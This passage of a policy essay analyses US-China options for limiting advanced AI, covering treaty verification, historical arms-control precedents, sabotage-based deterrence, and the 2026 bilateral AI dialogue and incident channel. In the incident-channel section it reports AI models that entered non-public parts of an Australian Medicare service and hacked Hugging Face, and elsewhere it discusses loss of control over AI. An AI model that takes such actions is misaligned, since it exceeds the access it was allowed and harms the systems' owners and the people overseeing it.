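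Democracies have refused inspectors too. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its dwindling military stocks, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and its rivals did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could see them. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq, in the interwar talks and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

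AI could make the trade-off worse. A data center may hold customers' data alongside military work, and Vaynman and Volpe note that Anthropic had placed a version of Claude in a top-secret government environment by late 2024. Inspectors might also learn how the models are trained. If a Chinese inspector brought home an American training method, that would narrow the gap the treaty was supposed to hold steady, and Washington would worry about this even if Beijing kept every other promise.

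But in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a country is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. The practical task is to find inspections that show compliance and little more. A neutral inspectorate might help if both countries trusted it to keep secrets and report violations. Better satellites and sensors could let each country monitor the other without entering its territory.

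What an agreement limits also matters. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Verifying the first means watching a few large plants that work slowly, while verifying the second means searching military bases for work that is quick and easy to disguise. Large AI data centers are more like the plants, and research into better algorithms is more like the work on the bases. A limit on chips should therefore be easier for both governments to accept than the research ban in the MIRI draft, although the draft's supporters have good reason to think that a chip limit would become less effective over time without a research ban.

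### Bargaining from a lead

Some skeptics would rather keep the American lead than give it up in exchange for a promise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He pictures advanced AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data center, with, for example, 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Countries that met its standards could join later, and he hopes every country eventually would.

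A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that nothing restrains either side in an evenly matched race, because whichever country slows down falls behind. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety research and still be in front. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for extending the US lead, to gain time and leverage, and for work on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later.

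Amodei has since moved closer to supporting a joint slowdown. In a September essay, he urged the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In December he opposed a pause by the United States alone. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also doubted that a joint halt would last. He preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Chip controls and limits on distillation would hold back Chinese labs, which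 compete with the company Amodei runs.

Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to keep its lead, but they want it to go "as quickly as possible", with no pause at the end. A lead used that way provides no extra time for safety.

A different problem for Amodei's version is how China would respond. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he asks what Beijing would do if Washington gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. China would have every reason to act before the United States gained that advantage, just as the swordsmen in Amodei's comparison would before the Marines arrived. Amodei's language may also make negotiation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out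 of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader objects that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

A large US lead may also delay the bargain it is meant to improve. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that serious talks on control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but did agree on limits in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles. However, Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to satellites, which had made missile silos easy to count. Because both changes came before the agreement, this case can't show which mattered more. If satellites did, better verification would help a treaty more than a longer lead would.

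The lead would have to be long to achieve what its supporters want. Amodei's comparison assumes a lead of three years, while the United States is ahead by months. A few months would allow a short delay for safety tests, but not the decade-long one that Plan A asks for.

### What past treaties show

Skeptics often cite Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, and Coe and Vaynman find that both Britain and France thought the inspections were effective. The inspectors missed some violations, partly because Germany trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of their reach. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a country could rent chips abroad.

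But other governments knew about the German violations, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, and the treaty failed because those governments lacked the will to enforce it. In 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy larger than Versailles allowed. Germany also had an unusual motive to cheat, because the war's winners had imposed the treaty on it, whereas Washington and Beijing would choose their own terms.

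The case still supports a broader doubt about whether an agreement could be enforced. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that even if countries could reliably detect violations, they could not force a sufficiently powerful government to stop. That is probably true of the United States and China, but either could respond to a violation by restarting its own program, as in Gan's model, if it acted in time.

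The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent for the skeptics. The United States gave up its biological weapons program in 1969, and the treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons for all its members but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then expanded a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

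One superpower complied while the other cheated for nearly two decades, which is close to what Dodge and Hochberg fear. Fear seems to have been part of the motive, since veterans of the Soviet program later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have eased that fear and exposed the program. The violation did not give Moscow a decisive lead, because both sides still had nuclear weapons. A secret AI program might give the cheater a far greater advantage in far less time. It would be as easy to hide as a biological laboratory if it needed only a few researchers, but much harder if it needed a large data center.

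The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 held for much longer. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

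In the second round, the negotiators found a narrower method. The Americans proposed giving inspectors stationed at one missile factory a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspectors would have missed some cheating, but both governments decided that was acceptable. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

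The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty steadied relations between East and West, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew. Imperfect inspections were enough while both governments wanted the missiles gone, but detecting a violation could not save the treaty once Russia wanted such missiles again.

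An AI treaty would need its own version of the factory sensor, and the two countries might have to find one quickly. The INF talks took seven years. Anthropic says that the infrastructure and trust behind such treaties took decades to build and that "we don't have that long," as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

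## The case for relying on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think the United States and China could restrain each other without a treaty, because each can already threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

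They expect a voluntary pause to fail, for much the same reasons the treaty skeptics give. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and each country would suspect the other of working in secret. They think a treaty with no force behind it would be "toothless".

### How the threat would work

Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. If the Americans lost control of the AI, China would be in danger, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that Beijing would therefore try to stop the project, and that Washington would do the same to a Chinese one. Spies would first find out what to attack. Hackers or blackmailed employees might then corrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the cooling system or a nearby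 power plant, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data center. If both governments expect such attacks, neither has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first.

A government could bury its data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would add years and enormous cost without keeping out hackers or disloyal employees. A rival could also attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives governments already have, not calling for attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten such projects anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats stabilizing.

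Nuclear deterrence stops countries from using weapons they already have. MAIM would have to stop them from building something, and it relies on a much milder punishment. Let s be the chance that a rival finds a forbidden project, attacks it and stops it in time. Let V be what the project's owner gains if it succeeds, and C what the owner loses if the rival stops it. The threat deters when

s × C > (1 − s) × V

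Nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If that chance is 5 percent, the threat deters an attack when retaliation would be more than 19 times as bad as a successful attack would be good. Sabotage might only destroy a data center and set a government back a few months, so the threat of sabotage works only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed.

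Sabotage also succeeds only if the rival sees the project in time, decides to attack and stops the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 percent chance of happening if the previous ones do. Then s is about 51 percent, and the loss must be about as large as the gain. If faster progress halves the chance of seeing the project in time, s falls to about 26 percent and the loss must be almost three times the gain. The rival could make up the difference by threatening something worse than sabotage, but that would increase the risk of war.

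| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI sabotage | Effect of faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the danger in time | Sensors detect a missile launch within minutes | Spies or inspectors must learn what a data center is doing | Less time to find out |
| A known threshold | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, which each side may define differently | A project may cross the line before anyone notices |
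| A response that works | Hidden submarines can still retaliate | The attack must stop the research | Better methods need fewer chips, leaving less to attack |
| Limits on escalation | Both sides fear nuclear war | Small attacks seem usable but could spread | Leaders have to decide in haste |

### Seeing the project and drawing a line

A large data center is easy to see, but no one can tell from the outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, because a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons unrelated to a violation, as Iraq did.

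Officials also have to understand what the project means. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Delaney puts this at about 70 percent because he expects Chinese understanding of AI to improve greatly, although officials may still find predictions of sudden dominance hard to accept. The other two premises are that China will act on that belief and that the United States will then give way, so all three are less likely to hold together than the first is alone.

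Rapid AI progress makes all of this harder. In Gan's main example, the second half of the progress from automated coding to superhuman research takes about three months. A government that discovered a project at the halfway point would have only that long to confirm what it had found, choose a response and carry it out.

A country relying on threats of sabotage would also need to know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, but AI progress may not have one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that a decisive lead may depend more on the gap between two countries than on any single advance. For example, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival's at level 15 but not one at level 29. Anyone watching an AI project would see many small improvements, none of which clearly justified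 an attack.

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the line must be set at a level of progress that outsiders can monitor, and early enough that stopping a project there would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. But an early line would cover a lot of ordinary business. If the line were AI systems doing AI research, Anthropic would already have crossed it, since it estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of that work.

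Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. That would help, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that these warnings would get through to everyone who matters. The threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and a leader who doesn't could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Whether sabotage would stop the work

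Sabotage looks feasible at present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five would protect them against the most determined operations by major states. But the same weak security could let a rival steal a model, and a country that can catch up by stealing a model has less reason to risk a war by sabotaging it.

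Breaking into a company is also easier than crippling a well-guarded project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. Defenders may soon have many AI systems finding and fixing flaws in their software. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left, and the standoff would become much more dangerous.

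Even a successful attack may only delay AI development. Researchers who lose a data center still know their methods and may have kept copies of the model elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence would probably slow AI without permanently stopping it, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. Eventually developers could surpass today's best models without a large data center, perhaps by spreading the training over many smaller ones, and a rival would no longer have an obvious target. Gan builds on their point by measuring how the response window shrinks during a pause.

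An attack can also lead a country to hide its work. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better-hidden nuclear weapons program. An AI program that needed few chips would be easier to hide than Iraq's was.

Software-driven progress weakens this condition more than the other three, because it makes a project less dependent on machines that someone can bomb. That change may take years, since AI research still uses a great many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't need the standoff to last forever. They imagine it ending in a slow attempt at superintelligence under international supervision, with the countries negotiating how to share the benefits, but that would itself require an ambitious agreement.

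### The danger of a preventive attack

A government that carried out the threat would be attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and settling the steps of escalation beforehand. Those precautions don't help if the attacker is wrong about the target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a country whose rival has started hiding its AI work. The country mistakenly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced system yet, and considers firing missiles at it.

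Covert sabotage creates a different problem, because the victim may never learn who was responsible. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that this makes it hard to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. The victim may not even know that it was attacked. Training runs can also fail because of ordinary bugs, and a nervous government might mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate.

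The temptation to launch a preventive attack depends partly on whether AI could neutralize nuclear weapons. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks it could not. Nobody could realistically test a disarming first strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its control systems off from outside networks. So even a country with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney also expects that an attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal could leave dozens of warheads usable.

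If they are right, a country that falls behind in AI keeps its strongest protection and has much less reason to start a war over a data center. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it.

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, and the leading country may also be tempted to strike. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary published by LawAI, describe how a country that reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first might attack its rivals before they reached it too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a government might launch an AGI it knew was unfinished and unsafe, just to keep its rival from going first. A threat of sabotage could add to that pressure, since developers who expect an attack have reason to hurry.

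American policy analysts already discuss preventive action. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, described the report as a proposal to bomb data centers. The report recommends only an exercise, and it expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance. But officials in Beijing could easily misread it in the same way, and real preparations for sabotage would look far worse to them.

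### Whether threats help or hinder a treaty

Two simple models reach different conclusions. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root starts with a prisoners' dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players in a prisoners' dilemma cooperate.

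Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a similar dilemma but are more hopeful. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could steal or sabotage the leader's work. Shared restraint is also worth 3, so a country no longer gains by racing while its rival holds back. It would still race if its rival did, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. The numbers are rough judgments, but they show how the prospect of sabotage could move two countries from a prisoners' dilemma toward an assurance game.

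Threats of sabotage could push governments into a treaty in the same way. A country that expects its rival to sabotage a project gives up less by promising not to start it, and it has a reason to let inspectors in if that prevents an attack. Plan A combines threats with a treaty, because each country would agree to put its new data centers where the other could attack them.

MAIM could not fully replace a treaty, because it needs much of what a treaty would contain. The two governments would have to agree on a threshold for sabotage, understand how the other would respond and probably accept inspections. They would also have to leave their data centers exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which helped maintain mutual assured destruction by keeping Washington and Moscow vulnerable to each other's missiles.

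The same threats could make negotiations harder. Inspectors need a list of data centers, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Mueller describes hardening and concealing AI facilities as one way to avert an attack, but a treaty would require governments to disclose those facilities. To be ready to sabotage each other's AI systems, both countries' hackers would also have to break into them in advance. A country that discovered a break-in could reasonably suspect theft or an imminent attack.

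These problems are smaller if an agreement comes first. Inspectors would know what counts as a violation, and a government that found one could restart its own program before considering sabotage. Without an agreement, each side has to guess which actions would warrant sabotage and whether the other has taken them.

Some critics want to move away from preventive threats altogether. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Making the industry harder to disrupt conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centers stay vulnerable. The rideout strategy would make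 a preventive attack less tempting, but it deliberately does nothing to slow AI, so both countries could still race into an intelligence explosion.

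## The case for small steps, and what the two governments have agreed

Some people who favor limits on AI think Washington and Beijing are not ready to negotiate them. They want the two governments to start by talking regularly, agreeing on what counts as a dangerous incident, and building agencies that could carry out a deal. Some of this has begun. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments set up an AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government accepted any limit on the AI its country may develop.

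### Who would carry out a deal

Advocates of small steps disagree about how much trust the two governments need. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each government need only see a loss of control over AI as a danger to itself. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. The think tank suspects that party leaders worry less about Chinese labs, which they believe they can manage, than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

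Even two willing governments might struggle to carry out a deal, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The work includes testing frontier models, judging the security risks, weighing the effects on industry, negotiating abroad and getting a decision from top leaders. In both countries it is spread across many agencies, and the people who know most about testing models tend to have the least power, a problem the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

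Among US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models. But companies work with it voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. Its standing is also shaky. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority, but mostly over cybersecurity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China because they grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. His department has little experience with AI, and his staff is small.

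In China, the Cyberspace Administration approves AI services for release, while other bodies handle industrial policy, economic planning, policing and intelligence. The foreign ministry can speak for China at AI talks but cannot give orders to any of these bodies. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of universities and research institutes. Several members run tests, but the network itself does not, so an American official would have no obvious person to contact to compare results.

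An earlier dialogue between American and Chinese officials had already failed after a single round, held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no second round followed. The Asia Society blames the choice of delegates, mostly generalist diplomats and White House staff who had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models. That may be part of the reason, but a new American president took office two months after the nuclear statement and might have dropped a better-staffed dialogue too.

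The Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one to two years. By then, experts might be comparing test methods under the oversight of senior officials, and a few narrow measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons might be in place. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement, the main reasons for wanting a pause, would be on the agenda only in the Asia Society's most optimistic scenario.

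*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance center in Shanghai, makes a similar case. They think the political and technical conditions for broad cooperation are missing, and that this makes regular communication more valuable in itself. They also call chip sales the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. That would make progress on safety depend on one of the hardest disputes between the two countries.

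### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments described the May summit in Beijing differently. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement a month later. The American account came mainly from interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, and that he wanted to spread American practices and values abroad. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington emphasized deals across the whole summit while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

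A protocol against terrorists would not require either government to restrain itself, and Bessent ruled out going further before the next summit. "We can't pause," he said on September 8, because China would not. In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks, China's state broadcaster asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also demanded that the United States first show that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington could largely meet the second demand, since American labs already face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese labs do.

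Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and called the talks successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry later described them as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The Geneva meeting had taken place outside those consultations.

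Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and this time the two written accounts nearly matched. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), said the next exchange would be "in November", while the White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said "by November". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. The Chinese list kept "AI". Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence in the usual sense.

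The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

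Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed that they were setting up a direct line for alerts. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried the speech, reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the testing work that Bessent described. Six days after the speech, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain pact between the United States and nine other countries (曾, 2026,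 *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The accounts diverged again after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he described the promise more narrowly, as covering "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). That account does not mention a military agreement.

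If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the promise would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would not slow an intelligence explosion, because a country could keep a human in charge of every military operation while its labs automated AI research as fast as they could. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on the day he met Xi that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

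It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it two days before the leaders met. On November 24, five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November, and neither government is known to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting itself as that round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. As of early December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have tariffs and the future of a trade truce to discuss.

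The Center for American Progress proposed five first steps before the September talks, and they offer a modest standard for judging the results.

| Proposed step | Announced by early December |
|---|---|
| A direct line for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, but without public rules for using it |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing AI development, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue on risks and benefits |
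| A joint declaration that safety research should be public | Nothing |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control | Separate accounts, with human control stressed in the Chinese one |

### What an incident channel can do

The channel is meant to reduce the risk that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. Had the model entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A prompt call from Washington could have given them another explanation before they retaliated.

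The call would help less if an attacker could make the same one. Suppose Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. It believes Washington would report nine out of ten accidents, but would also pass off six out of ten attacks as accidents. A call then lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 40 percent. If the caller also has to hand over technical records that are hard to fake, so that only one attack in ten could pass as an accident, the estimate falls to 10 percent.

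Silence would also become more alarming. In the second case, if no call came, Beijing would put the chance of an attack at 90 percent. That inference is sound only if both governments agree on which incidents they must report. If Washington stayed silent because it thought the incident too minor to report, Beijing could mistake the silence for a sign of an attack, so a badly defined channel could make a crisis worse.

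The two governments have not published such a definition. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack.

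Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what the governments needed to settle, including which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report it, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary.

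Agreeing on a threshold will be awkward, partly because the US keeps its own threshold secret. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models need government attention, and American officials are unlikely to show it to China. The two governments could start with China's official AI safety framework, which is public, grades risks and covers loss of control. The Asia Society considers it a natural reference for technical talks. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a briefing in which American officials tell their Chinese counterparts about the July incident, when an OpenAI system hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, and then take questions.

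Even a well-run channel would give neither government a new way to detect cheating on a treaty. If a covert project that broke the treaty lost control of its AI, the government running it could not report the accident without revealing the project, so it would probably keep quiet and leave its rival to guess. The channel can calm two governments that want to avoid a clash, but it gives them no reason to stop racing.

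### Whether small steps use up the time

The main objection to starting small is that the preparations could take so long that a deal would no longer help. The Asia Society wrote in June 2026, so its one to two years of preparation would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The governments would not have the institutions to negotiate limits until then, and inspectors would still need time to build and test their methods. The Asia Society's timetable and Gan's are both guesses, but if the 18 months in Gan's main example began in December 2026, AI would surpass human scientists by mid-2028, before negotiators on the slower schedule had started on limits.

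However, small steps can delay a binding deal only if one is available. Bessent has ruled out a pause, Trump opposes global rules, and Chinese officials have pushed back against a slowdown, so the channel and the dialogue have not displaced a treaty that was about to happen. They could displace one later if leaders presented each summit's announcement as proof that they had the problem under control. The talks also depend on a few busy officials, and if Bessent's staff spend an hour negotiating over terminology, they can't spend it defining loss of control.

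Much therefore depends on which steps come first. Comparing test methods would help later negotiators set a ceiling on AI capability, and a shared definition of loss of control could become the trigger for a pause. An agreement on farm trade would do neither, and it wouldn't give either government people who can evaluate a model. It may still improve relations, and George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggested that the two sides might begin with easier subjects such as agriculture to build trust.

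Goodwill from trade can also disappear quickly. The AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The leaders met anyway, which is mildly encouraging, but a worse trade dispute could end the AI talks for reasons unrelated to safety. A separate technical group that kept meeting through such disputes would be more useful than another sentence in a summit statement.

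A treaty needs capable agencies, as the gradualists argue, but governments can draft its terms before all of those agencies exist. The Asia Society itself says that governments built their nuclear institutions only after the bomb had transformed their rivalry. Washington and Beijing could now work out possible limits, and the conditions for using them, while they build the agencies to apply them. The Center for American Progress takes a similar position, arguing that neither government has to accept a pause today but both should have real options if human control begins to fail. Those options would have to be nearly finished beforehand, because an intelligence explosion could leave little time to negotiate.

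## How fast either side could break out

The time a government would have to catch a cheater depends partly on how far apart the two countries are when they stop. The best downloadable Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three months on one broad index and by six or seven months in hacking. But those are the gaps when both countries are working at full speed. In a Chinese breakout, the United States would have stopped, so if China had been copying American advances, it would have less and less left to copy.

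### The gap between public models

An open-weight model is one that people can download and run themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day on which a closed, publicly available model scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

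Open models lag further behind in hacking than on Epoch AI's general index, where they have trailed by an average of four months since January. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' hacking ability for Epoch AI, a research group. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the 157 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored in March and the 162 that GPT-5.5 scored in April. By October the leading models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

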